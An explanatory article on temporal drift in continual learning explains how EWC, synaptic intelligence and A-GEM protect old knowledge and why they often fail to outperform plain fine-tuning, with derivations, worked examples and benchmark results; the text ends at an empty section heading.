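# Why continual learning methods often fail to beat fine-tuning when data drifts over time

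## Drift over time, forgetting and the fine-tuning baseline

Continual learning is the study of models that keep learning from data arriving in sequence, instead of training once on a fixed dataset. Its best-known difficulty is forgetting, which means that a neural network tends to lose what it learned before when it learns something new. Widely used methods to prevent this include elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI), which limit changes to the weights that mattered for old data, and averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM), which corrects updates that would hurt the model's performance on a stored sample of old examples.

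Hospitals, news sites and satellite-mapping services also receive their data in sequence, so these methods seem well suited to them. The simplest alternative is fine-tuning, which keeps training the current model on each new batch without any protection against forgetting. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared these approaches on six tasks with data spanning years, and none of the three methods consistently beat fine-tuning on later data. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025), which used some of the same datasets, also found no consistent gain from EWC or A-GEM. How the data changes and which part of it the test covers explain much of this result.

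### Fine-tuning, joint training and forgetting

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into a prediction. During training, a loss function L measures how wrong the predictions are on a small batch of examples, and the gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With weights θ and step size η, the update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). The loss depends only on the current batch, so nothing in the update preserves the network's performance on examples it no longer sees.

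Suppose the data comes in time slices, one per month or year. Fine-tuning takes the model from the previous slice and continues gradient descent on the new slice alone; some papers call this "naive" training, or list it as "None". Joint training pools every slice so far and trains on them together. Yao and colleagues call joint training empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in their main test, but *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) uses ERM for a separate model trained on each year. Joint training also requires storing the old data and going through it again at each update, which takes a lot of compute for large language models. In *TiC-LM*, whose data covers eleven years of web pages, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) retrained their from-scratch reference models only about every two years.

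Fine-tuning has no mechanism to prevent forgetting, but each round starts from weights trained on earlier slices, and a few hundred steps on new data need not erase what was learned from them. Madaan and colleagues measured the benefit on monthly news text by comparing models updated month after month with models that each started from the same pretrained network and trained on only one month. The models updated in sequence predicted later months better. Fine-tuning is therefore a stronger baseline than its simplicity suggests, and a protective method has to add to what the weights already retain.

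A model can lose much of its accuracy on earlier data after training on later data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced EWC, attributes this to changes in weights that mattered for an old task as they adjust to suit a new one. Mixing data from all tasks during training prevents this forgetting, because the weights then have to suit every task at once.

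In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), fitting the newest data more thoroughly made performance on the old data worse. They trained a small network on twenty tasks in turn, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a fixed angle. With one pass through each task's data, the network ended with an average accuracy of 53 per cent over all twenty tasks. With five passes it ended at 43 per cent, and had lost an average of 40 points on each earlier task since learning it. A network trained on the shuffled data of all tasks improved from 83 to 89 per cent with the extra passes.

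Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*, describe a tension between plasticity, the ability to take in new knowledge, and stability, the ability to keep old knowledge. Too much plasticity causes forgetting, and too much stability hinders learning. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the second problem when they tied every weight equally strongly to its old value. The network retained much of its first task but could not learn the next one properly. Any method that protects old knowledge has to balance the two, and the right balance depends on how useful the old data still is.

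### What changes when data drifts

Temporal drift is change over calendar time in the distribution of inputs and labels. Ignoring it hurts performance. Madaan and colleagues report that a news-summarisation model trained once, in January 2012, had about 30 per cent higher perplexity on later months than a model updated monthly (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text).

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines drift as a change in the joint probability of inputs X and labels Y, which it factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X). P(X) is how often each input occurs. P(Y | X) is how likely each label is for a given input, and this is what a classifier tries to learn. Either factor can change while the other stays the same.

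Changed inputs are easiest to see in Yearbook, a Wild-Time dataset of American high-school students' portraits from 1930 to 2013. The task is to classify each student as male or female. Hairstyles, glasses and how often students smiled changed over those decades, so a model trained on early portraits later receives portraits unlike any it was trained on. The early portraits are still correctly labelled but have become less typical.

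Label frequencies can change too. Yao and colleagues plotted them for every dataset in their benchmark and found that they changed over time in all of them, including a set of HuffPost headlines to be sorted into eleven news categories. If a headline's wording is equally common in business and technology stories, the better guess is whichever category has more stories. When business stories outnumber technology stories by 60 to 40, that is "business". If the proportions reverse, it becomes "technology", even though the wording within each category stays the same. The example also shows that the kinds of drift overlap. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) point out in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that label frequencies cannot change unless the inputs change or the link between inputs and labels does, because P(Y) is P(Y | X) averaged over the inputs.

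Old examples lose the most usefulness when the relationship between input and label changes. Another Wild-Time task is to predict the subject category of a research paper on the preprint server arXiv from its title. Yao and colleagues note that "neural network attack" began as a computer-security phrase and gradually became more common in machine learning. Similar words in a title now make a different category more likely, so an old example can teach a model an answer that is no longer the best one. Webb and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a change in tax law can make a compliant taxpayer non-compliant even though the taxpayer has done nothing new.

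The terms for these kinds of drift are inconsistent. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses "covariate shift" for changed inputs, "prior probability shift" for changed label frequencies and "concept shift" for a changed link between inputs and labels, whereas Webb and colleagues list "prior probability shift" as a name for a changed link. Real data also seldom fits neatly into these categories. Iovine and colleagues describe Yearbook as mostly a matter of changing inputs, but long hair was surely a better clue to a student's sex in 1950 than in 1975, so the link changed too.

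Drift also differs in whether old patterns return. After a sudden change, a series of small steps, or a period in which old and new patterns coexist, the old patterns may never come back. *CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial drifting data, defines recurring drift as the return of an old concept, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as an example. Memory of the past is much more useful when drift recurs, since a model of electricity demand that has forgotten last winter will predict next winter's demand less accurately. Lu and colleagues observe that research on one-way drift concentrates on recovering accuracy quickly, while research on recurring drift concentrates on finding the old concept that best matches the present.

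Few real datasets clearly either return to old patterns or move steadily away from them. Yao and colleagues found that models trained on Yearbook portraits up to 1970 did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s. Some older styles may have come back, or the portraits from the early 1980s may just be harder to classify.

### The task sequences behind the methods

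Researchers who developed EWC and related methods mostly tested them on ordinary datasets turned into sequences of tasks, which are quite unlike data that drifts over time. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) describes two common ways to create these sequences, permutation and splitting. The dataset is usually MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

Permuted MNIST goes back to *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013). For each new task, the experimenter reorders the pixels of every image in the same random way. The reordered images look like static to a person, but a fully connected network has no built-in notion of which pixels are neighbours, so each task is as hard as the original. After each round of training, the experimenter tests the network on the current task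 and all the earlier ones. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (2018) calls the experiment a mainstay of the field. Split MNIST instead divides the digits into pairs, and the network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9.

In both designs, every old task stays valid. A seven with its pixels shuffled as in task 1 is still a seven after task 10, and it counts as much toward the final score as a seven from the latest task. The tasks also don't contradict one another, so a large enough network could in principle get all of them right, and forgetting any of them only lowers the score.

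Permuted MNIST also shows little about how a method affects future learning. Each reordering is random, so the earlier ones are almost no help in predicting the next, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato describe the input distributions of the tasks as unrelated. A method could therefore make the network worse at coping with gradual change without lowering its score on this benchmark. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) calls the benchmark "an unrealistic best case scenario for continual learning".

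Small changes make such sequences more like real drift. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), every other task returns to the first permutation, so the drift recurs and memory is useful for more than tests on old tasks. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) separates changes in the inputs from changes in the link between inputs and labels, using two versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. One version scrambles a central patch of each picture but keeps the correct label. The other gives wrong labels to 10, 30 or 50 per cent of a chosen set of pictures, without altering the pictures themselves.

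### Backward, current and forward performance

How good a method looks therefore depends on which slices it is tested on. Backward performance is how well the current model does on past slices. Current performance is how well it does on held-out data from the slice it has just trained on. Many papers call this in-distribution performance. Forward performance is how well it does on slices that come after its training data. The invented accuracies below, in per cent, are for two models that have each trained on slices 1 to 3 in order.

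| Model | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 (latest) | Slice 4 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 70 | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| Protected | 85 | 86 | 87 | 80 |

The protected model averages 85.5 on the two past slices, against 75 for the fine-tuned model, but it scores three points lower on the latest slice and five points lower on the unseen one. The usual summary in continual learning is average accuracy over all tasks so far, and by that measure the protected model wins by 86 to 80. For someone who has to deploy a model next month, the fine-tuned one is the better choice because it is more accurate on newer data.

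Comparisons down a column of such a table are safer than comparisons along a row, because two models tested on the same slice face the same difficulty. Along a row, the fine-tuned model's drop from 90 to 85 may only mean that slice 4 is harder, not that the model failed to keep up. Iovine and colleagues make this point with Yearbook. One of their models, for a year around 1970, scored about 99 per cent on its own year and 77 per cent on the years after it, but it still reached about 90 per cent of the accuracy of models trained on those later years.

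The literature has no agreed measure of forward performance. Many papers report "forward transfer", but the phrase stands for different quantities:

- Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take accuracy on the next task before any training on it, subtract the accuracy of a randomly initialised network on that task, and average over tasks.
- Yao and colleagues use the phrase for plain performance on future time slices, with nothing subtracted.
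- Li and colleagues take the log-perplexity of each model on each later month, subtract that of a model trained on all the data up to July 2024, and average; lower is better.

If the invented slices had two equally common labels, a random network would score about 50. The fine-tuned model's 85 on slice 4 would then count as 35 under Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition and 85 under Yao and colleagues'. Definitions of "backward transfer" also differ. For Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, it is the change in accuracy on a task since the model first learned it, so a model that learned slice 1 badly and stayed bad at it shows no loss. Li and colleagues instead average how far each model falls short of their reference model on older months, so a model that never learned those months well would score badly.

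## How EWC and synaptic intelligence protect important weights

EWC and SI both add a penalty to the loss on new data. The penalty grows as a weight moves away from the value it had after training on old data, and it grows faster for weights that were more important for that data. EWC measures importance once, after training on the old data ends, whereas SI accumulates its measure throughout training.

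EWC and synaptic intelligence both depend on large networks having more weights than a task needs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that many different settings of the weights give the same performance on a task, so a good setting for the new task probably exists close to the one found for the old task. The penalty steers training towards that nearby setting.

### Deriving the EWC penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights. Before any data arrives, a prior p(θ) describes how plausible each setting of the weights θ is. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior p(θ | D) by multiplying the prior by the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the observed data D. If the data comes in an old part and a new part, the rule in logarithms is:

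log p(θ | D_old, D_new) = log p(D_new | θ) + log p(θ | D_old) + constant

The posterior after the old data replaces the prior. The term log p(D_new | θ) is the negative of the ordinary training loss. The term log p(θ | D_old) contains all the information the old data provides about the weights, so if it is available, training on the new data doesn't require the old examples.

Nobody can store that term exactly for a neural network, since it gives a plausibility to every combination of perhaps millions of weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian, using a standard technique called the Laplace approximation. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps. Let θ* be the weights at the end of training on the old data. If training has reached a minimum, the slope of −log p(θ | D_old) is zero there, and the function nearby looks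 like a bowl with its lowest point at θ*. A second-order Taylor expansion describes the bowl by its curvature:

−log p(θ | D_old) ≈ ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*) + constant

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. EWC makes two further simplifications to avoid it. It substitutes the Fisher information, which needs only first derivatives, and it keeps only the diagonal of that matrix, a single number F_i for each weight. This ignores any way in which a change to one weight could make up for a change to another. The approximate posterior is then a Gaussian centred on θ*, and its precision (the inverse of its variance) for weight i is proportional to F_i. Putting this back into Bayes' rule and reversing the signs gives the loss that EWC minimises:

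L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here L_new(θ) is the loss on the new data alone, θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_i is its value after training on the old data, and F_i is its importance to the old data. The penalty strength λ sets how much the old data counts relative to the new, and when λ is zero, EWC is the same as fine-tuning. Huszár's derivation has the number of old examples in place of λ, while Kirkpatrick and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune.

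Kirkpatrick and colleagues call the method elastic because the penalty acts like a spring that ties each weight to its old value. The spring has stiffness λF_i and pulls with force λF_i(θ_i − θ*_i), which grows in proportion to how far the weight has moved. The weight settles where this pull balances the pull of the new data. For example, if a weight's old value is 0 and the new loss is quadratic with curvature 1 and a minimum at 1, the weight settles at 0.1 when the stiffness is 9 and at about 0.91 when the stiffness is 0.1.

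### What the Fisher information measures

The Fisher information of weight i is an average of squared derivatives:

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_i)²

The average runs over the old inputs x and, for each input, over labels y drawn from the model's own predictions. The derivative measures how much the log-probability of a label changes when the weight increases slightly. A weight that has no effect on any prediction has a Fisher value of zero, so EWC does not penalize changes to it.

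*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) gives another interpretation of the penalty. For small changes Δθ_i, ½ Σ F_i Δθ_i² approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the change, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. EWC therefore penalises changes in the model's predictions for old inputs.

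For example, a logistic classifier with one weight and an input of 1 predicts label 1 with some probability p. The squared derivative of the log-likelihood is (1 − p)² if the label is 1 and p² if the label is 0. Averaging these with the model's own probabilities gives the Fisher value, F = p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the model is undecided (p = 0.5) but only 0.0099 when it is confident (p = 0.99).

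Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested how well the Fisher values identify important weights by adding random noise to a network that had learned the Atari game Breakout. The score fell less when the noise was larger on weights with low Fisher values than when it was spread evenly over all the weights, so the values do help identify important weights. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher values, also lowered the score, which means the values underestimated the importance of some weights.

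Even rough importance values seem to work better than treating every weight as equally important. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that EWC performed significantly better with Fisher values than with equal ones. A substitute that needs less computation, taken from the running record of squared gradients that many optimisers already keep, also performed significantly better than equal values.

### What the first EWC experiments showed

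On permuted MNIST, plain gradient descent forgot the first task as it learned the second, and forgot more with each further task. EWC learned three permutations in turn and kept high accuracy on all of them. Over longer sequences, Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared EWC with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and had earlier been used against forgetting. They tuned dropout with a random search over settings and stopped training when the error on the tasks seen so far kept rising. Its average accuracy still fell well below that of EWC, whose error grew only modestly.

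"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" measured whether different tasks relied on the same weights. When two tasks differed only in the order of pixels in a small central square, the same weights had high Fisher values for both tasks throughout the network. When almost the whole image was permuted, the tasks used largely different weights in the early layers and shared weights only near the output. EWC could therefore learn a very different task using early-layer weights that mattered little to the first. Consecutive slices of drifting data are usually more like the small change, so learning a new slice probably requires adjusting the same weights that EWC protects.

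In each run of the harder Atari experiment, a network learned ten games in random order, returning to each several times. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0, for random play, to a cap of 1, for human level or better, for a maximum total of 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, it learned several, though it didn't match ten separate networks trained on one game each. A separate module that identified the current game and a small set of weights specific to each game also helped the network. Old games, like the old digit tasks, stayed valid and counted fully toward the score.

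### More than two slices

The derivation above has one old dataset and one new one. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed using a separate penalty for each of the two earlier tasks, to keep the network close to the weights it had after learning each one. *Three types of incremental learning*, a widely used 2022 comparison of methods, still defines EWC this way, with a separate set of Fisher values and a separate anchor θ* for every earlier dataset.

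Huszár objects that using a separate penalty for each earlier task counts the oldest data more than once. Training on task B already penalizes moving away from the weights learned on task A, so a penalty centered on the weights after B includes the information from A. Adding another penalty centered on the weights after A counts A's data a second time.

In an example with one weight, three equally large slices of data have best values of 0, 1 and 2 for that weight. Each slice's loss is quadratic with curvature 1, and λ is 1. Joint training would put the weight at the average, 1. EWC puts it at 0 after slice 1 and at 0.5 after slice 2. If separate penalties then tie it to 0 and 0.5, training on slice 3 moves it only to 0.83, an average in which slice 1 counts for a half, slice 2 for a sixth and slice 3 for a third. If a single penalty ties it to 0.5 instead, with the combined curvature of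 both earlier slices, the weight moves to 1 and each slice counts for a third.

Huszár's correction follows this pattern, with one anchor at the most recent weights and one running sum of Fisher values. Huszár adds that giving later tasks a larger λ can offset the bias, so the bias may never show up in experiments with tuned settings.

In *Progress & Compress*, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) turned the single-anchor form into a method called online EWC. After slice t, the stored importance of each weight is F*_t = γF*_{t−1} + F_t, where F_t is the Fisher value from the latest slice and γ is at most 1. Older contributions fade if γ is below 1. They note that the running sum is an approximation, because each old Fisher value was computed at the network's old weights. It should be recomputed whenever the weights change, but this would require the old data. Chaudhry and colleagues independently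 developed a similar version, EWC++, which updates a moving average of the Fisher values at every training step.

Online EWC needs much less memory than EWC with separate penalties. When Schwarz and colleagues trained a network to read fifty alphabets one after another, EWC with separate penalties had to store 11.1 million numbers by the end, compared with 446,000 for online EWC. Accuracy over all fifty alphabets was 67 per cent with separate penalties, 70 per cent with online EWC and 26 per cent with fine-tuning. In a smaller test on five MNIST permutations, separate penalties preserved more accuracy on the first task than online EWC did, as Huszár's argument predicts.

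In the same experiments, Schwarz and colleagues also measured how well a protected network learns something new, which matters more for drifting data. They trained networks on one to five Atari games and then on another game. With either form of EWC, the networks scored between 49 and 57 per cent of what a network trained only on the new game achieved. With fine-tuning, they scored between 98 and 125 per cent. Schwarz and colleagues attribute the difference to accumulated Fisher penalties that constrain the weights too tightly. The games had little in common. EWC's disadvantage was smaller on a series of similar mazes, where online EWC benefited from its earlier training, but less than fine-tuning did.

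### How the Fisher computation changes the results

Kirkpatrick and colleagues didn't specify exactly how to compute the Fisher values, and later researchers have done it in different ways. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five of them. The exact method goes through every old example and every possible label, which is slow when there are many classes. Faster methods use fewer examples, or only one label per example. That label can be drawn at random from the model's predictions, or it can be the true label, in which case the result is called the empirical Fisher.

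The shortcut that needs the least computation adds up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so opposite gradients cancel out. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −3 for some weight, the average of their squares is 9, but the square of their sum is 0. Van de Ven thinks this is probably the most common version in the literature, because two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use it.

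Van de Ven tested all five versions on Split CIFAR-10, which has five tasks of two classes each, and tuned λ separately for each. Accuracy is the average over all five tasks at the end of training.

| Fisher computation | Accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples, all labels (exact) | 84.9 | 972 |
| 500 examples, all labels | 84.6 | 668 |
| All examples, one label drawn from the predictions | 83.8 | 817 |
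| All examples, true label only (empirical) | 83.3 | 817 |
| Batches of 128, true labels, summed before squaring | 83.4 | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.5 | 627 |

The choice among the five versions of EWC changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points here, while every version beat fine-tuning by at least 14 points. On the easier Split MNIST, all five reached about 99 per cent. The best λ varied far more between versions, and on Split MNIST the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. A researcher who copies λ from a paper with a different implementation may therefore run EWC with almost no penalty or far too much, and van de Ven warns against copying it this way.

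The empirical Fisher also underestimates the exact Fisher when the model is confident and correct. In the one-weight classifier, if the true label is 1 and the model predicts it with probability 0.99, the empirical value is (1 − 0.99)² = 0.0001, about a hundredth of the exact value. A well-trained network is confident and correct on most of its training data, so the Fisher values and the EWC penalty almost vanish. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) traces much of EWC's forgetting to this effect. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), the EWC penalty was only about one ten-thousandth of the loss on the data when the Fisher values were computed after training had converged. The remedy was to compute them at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still sizeable.

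Liu and Chang propose reversing the sign of the network's raw outputs during the Fisher computation, so that confident correct predictions give large values. They tested this on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, with a network that learned 100 classes first and the rest in ten steps. Final accuracy over all the classes was 4 per cent with SI, 7 per cent with ordinary EWC, 20 per cent with online EWC and 31 per cent with the reversed outputs.

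Examples that the model fits badly dominate the empirical Fisher, so an EWC penalty computed from it may depend most on the old examples least worth preserving. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, trained small networks on artificial data in which 5 per cent of the labels were deliberately wrong. The mislabelled examples supplied 78 per cent of the total importance. Dividing each example's contribution by the squared size of its loss gradient, measured at the network's output, reduced their share to about 5 per cent. The same change raised accuracy by 2 points over ordinary EWC on ImageNet-R, a benchmark of unusual renderings of everyday objects, but made little difference on a set of language tasks.

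### How synaptic intelligence measures importance

*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) introduces a measure of weight importance that is computed during training, with no separate pass through the data afterwards. The measure is based on how a single small training step changes the loss. If weight i has gradient g_i and moves by δ_i, the loss changes by about g_i δ_i. For example, a weight with a gradient of −2 that moves by +0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02. The total change in the loss is about the sum of these products over all the weights.

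Adding up the products over a whole training run gives each weight's share of the total improvement:

ω_i = −Σ_t g_i(t) δ_i(t)

The minus sign makes ω_i positive for a weight that helped lower the loss. With very small steps and exact gradients, the ω_i values of all the weights add up to exactly the drop in the loss.

A weight's share alone says little about how much harm a later change would do, because the weight may have travelled a long way to earn it. SI therefore divides by the squared distance between the weight's values at the start and end of the task, Δ_i, and adds the results over all the tasks so far:

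Ω_i = Σ_tasks ω_i / (Δ_i² + ξ)

The damping term ξ is a small positive number that prevents the result from becoming enormous when a weight has hardly moved. The loss for the next task then has nearly the same form as in EWC:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + c Σ_i Ω_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

The anchor θ* is the set of weights at the end of the most recent task, and c is the symbol for the penalty strength in SI.

Zenke and colleagues divide by the squared distance so that the penalty mimics the old loss. If c = 1 and ξ is ignored, returning a weight to its starting value adds a penalty of Ω_i Δ_i² = ω_i, which is exactly the improvement in loss that moving the weight produced.

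Suppose two weights each lowered the loss by 0.4, one by moving 0.5 and the other by moving 2, and the damping term ξ is 0.1. Their importance values are 0.4 / (0.25 + 0.1) = 1.14 and 0.4 / (4 + 0.1) = 0.10. SI protects the weight that moved less almost twelve times as strongly because the loss is much more sensitive to it. If the next task pushes each weight by 0.5 and the penalty strength c is 0.1, the penalties are 0.029 and 0.002. Without damping, the importance values would have been 1.6 and 0.1, so ξ mostly weakens the protection of weights that moved only a little.

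Zenke and colleagues show that, for a simple bowl-shaped loss, synaptic intelligence's importance measure recovers the curvature of the loss. EWC uses the Fisher information to approximate the same curvature. They acknowledge that the argument for synaptic intelligence's penalty strictly holds only for two tasks, and they rely on experiments for longer sequences.

### What the first SI experiments showed

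On Split MNIST, a network without protection fell to chance accuracy on the first two pairs of digits after learning the fifth, while a network with SI lost only a little accuracy on them. On ten tasks of permuted MNIST, with ξ and c both at 0.1, SI did about as well as EWC and only slightly worse than a network trained on all ten tasks together. Zenke and colleagues also found that different tasks came to rely on different weights in the second layer with SI, but tended to use the same ones without it.

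In a third experiment, which used photographs, the network learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then five more tasks, each with ten classes from the related CIFAR-100. SI was more accurate than fine-tuning on every task except the last. When a model learns from time slices, accuracy on the last task corresponds to current performance, so this result fits the pattern in which protection improves performance on old tasks but not on the newest.

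Protecting weights sometimes helped new learning, though. When Zenke and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two halves of five classes each, SI raised accuracy on the second half by about 4.5 points over fine-tuning. They suggest that retaining what the network learned from the first half helped it generalise on the second. In the longer experiment, networks with SI also matched or beat networks trained from scratch on each of the smaller tasks, which had few examples per class. A penalty that keeps the weights near a good starting point can therefore reduce overfitting when new data is scarce.

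### Why noisy gradients inflate SI's importance

Each training step uses the gradient from a small batch of examples, which differs from the gradient over all the data. Zenke and colleagues recognised that this noise would make SI overestimate importance, and that c usually has to be below 1 to compensate. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, found that this overestimate accounts for most of the importance SI measures.

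Synaptic intelligence (SI) overestimates the importance of weights with noisy gradients because it uses the same batch both to move a weight and to estimate how much the move helped. Let g be the true gradient and n the noise in one batch. With step size η, the weight moves by −η(g + n), and SI records an improvement of η(g + n)². On average this is η(g² + n²), whereas the true improvement is ηg². A weight with a true gradient of zero and noise that alternates between +1 and −1 moves back and forth without reducing the loss, but its recorded importance grows by η at every step.

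In Benzing's experiments, the bias that noise added to SI's tally was five to six times as large as the rest. Benzing removed this bias by using one batch to move the weights and an independent batch to estimate the improvement, then isolated it by subtracting the corrected tally from the original. Using the corrected tally lowered average accuracy from 97.2 to 96.3 per cent on permuted MNIST and from 74.4 to 72.5 per cent on the CIFAR tasks, while using only the bias gave 97.2 and 75.1 per cent. If SI worked for the reason its derivation gives, the corrected tally should have done best.

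Benzing argues that the noise itself contains useful information. If a weight's gradient varies widely from batch to batch, individual predictions are sensitive to that weight, and the Fisher information measures the same sensitivity. With Adam, the optimiser used in these experiments, SI's importance score is roughly the square root of the Fisher value, so a weight with a hundred times the Fisher value of another would get about ten times the protection. Larger batches contain less noise, so they should make SI worse. Benzing confirmed this with batches of 2,048 examples, which reduced SI's accuracy on the CIFAR tasks to 70.0 per cent.

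EWC and SI are much more alike than their derivations suggest. In Benzing's tests, EWC scored 97.1 and 73.1 per cent on two benchmarks, close to SI on both. Because the two methods protect much the same weights, if both fail to beat fine-tuning on drifting data, that is weaker evidence than two independent failures would be.

### What both methods assume

Under Bayes' rule, the old posterior can serve as the prior for new data only if one set of weights is right for both. This assumption is reasonable for permuted MNIST but wrong when the link between inputs and labels has changed. For instance, the best category for a paper title containing "neural network attack" has changed, so no set of weights can be right for both periods from the title alone. Even exact Bayesian updating would settle on a compromise that depends on how many titles came from each period, and more accurate Fisher values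 would only bring EWC closer to that compromise. In the three-slice example, Huszár's correction moved the weight to 1, the best value for all the data together, but the best value for the latest slice was 2.

Both methods also add up each weight's importance over time, and the total never falls. EWC adds Fisher values, which are squares and so can't be negative. A weight's share in SI can be negative, but Benzing had to set negative shares to zero to reproduce the published results, and the official code does something similar. In the one-weight example, slice 3 moves the weight a third of the way from its previous position to the value that suits the new data best, while slice 10 moves it only a tenth of the way. *NORACL* (2026) derives the same kind of decline for a simplified, fixed-size network under EWC, where the proportion of new information the network can store falls as a power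 of the number of tasks.

A decay such as γ in online EWC stops this decline. With γ at 0.95, the value Schwarz and colleagues used for the fifty alphabets, each new slice in the one-weight example would eventually move the weight about 5 per cent of the way to that slice's optimum, however many slices had come before. But the decay depends only on age, so it reduces the importance of outdated knowledge and still-correct knowledge at the same rate.

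EWC measures how sensitive the model's predictions on old inputs are to each weight, and SI measures how much each weight helped reduce the loss during past training. Neither method compares old labels with current ones. After a change in tax law, a weight that encodes the repealed rule keeps the importance it was assigned when the rule was in force, and the penalty resists the change that would correct it.

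## How A-GEM constrains the gradient

EWC and SI reduce the old data to one importance value per weight and then discard the examples. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in 2017, and its faster successor A-GEM keep a small sample of the old examples, called an episodic memory. They check each update against these examples and change its direction if it would make the model worse on them, rather than adding a penalty to the loss.

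### GEM's constraint for each old task

GEM divides a fixed number of memory slots equally among the tasks and fills each share with the last examples of that task. While training on a new task, it minimises the loss on the new data without letting the loss on any earlier task's stored examples rise above its level when the new task began. The loss on those examples may fall, so training on new data can improve performance on old tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato decided against simply training on the stored examples because they expected the network to overfit to so few.

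Gradients can be used to test whether an update will raise the loss on old tasks. Let g be the gradient on the new batch and g_k the gradient on the stored examples of task k. For a small step of size η, the loss on those examples changes by about −η(g·g_k), where the dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the results. The old loss therefore rises when the dot product is negative, meaning the gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. The test is reliable only if steps are small and the stored examples represent the old task well.

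If any of the dot products is negative, GEM replaces g with the closest vector g̃ that satisfies every constraint:

minimise ½‖g − g̃‖² subject to g̃·g_k ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

This is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Written this way, it has one unknown per weight, or 1.1 million for the network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used on CIFAR-100. They instead solved an equivalent problem with one unknown per earlier task, at most 19 for a sequence of twenty. Most of GEM's computation goes into calculating a fresh gradient for every earlier task at every step.

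On the rotated digits, where fine-tuning forgot badly, GEM averaged 86 per cent accuracy after one pass through each task and 89 per cent after five. EWC averaged 55 and 61 per cent.

### A-GEM's single constraint

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced GEM's separate constraints with one. At each step, A-GEM draws a random batch from the stored examples of all earlier tasks and computes their average gradient, g_ref. If g·g_ref ≥ 0, it leaves the update alone. Otherwise it replaces g with:

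g̃ = g − (g·g_ref / g_ref·g_ref) g_ref

The subtraction removes the part of g that lies along g_ref. The result is perpendicular to g_ref, so a small step leaves the loss on the memory batch roughly unchanged. It is the closest vector to g that meets the constraint.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, with g = (3, −1) and g_ref = (−1, 1). The dot product is −4, so an ordinary step would raise the loss on the memory batch by about 4η. Because g_ref·g_ref is 2, the formula adds 2g_ref to g and gives g̃ = (1, 1). This protects the old data but slows progress on the new data, where the first-order drop in the loss falls from η(g·g) = 10η to η(g·g̃) = 2η. In general, the projection reduces this drop by a fraction cos²φ, here 80 per cent, where φ is the angle between g and g_ref.

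A single average constraint allows a step that harms one old task if it helps the others enough. In a test on CIFAR-100, the worst-affected task's accuracy on its stored examples fell by 15 points with A-GEM and 5 points with GEM. On test data the drops were almost the same, at 15 and 14 points. A-GEM also trained faster, taking 449 seconds on the CIFAR tasks compared with 5,238 for GEM. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues describe A-GEM as about 100 times faster, but their recorded training times imply that it was seven to twelve times faster.

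### Agreement and conflict under drift

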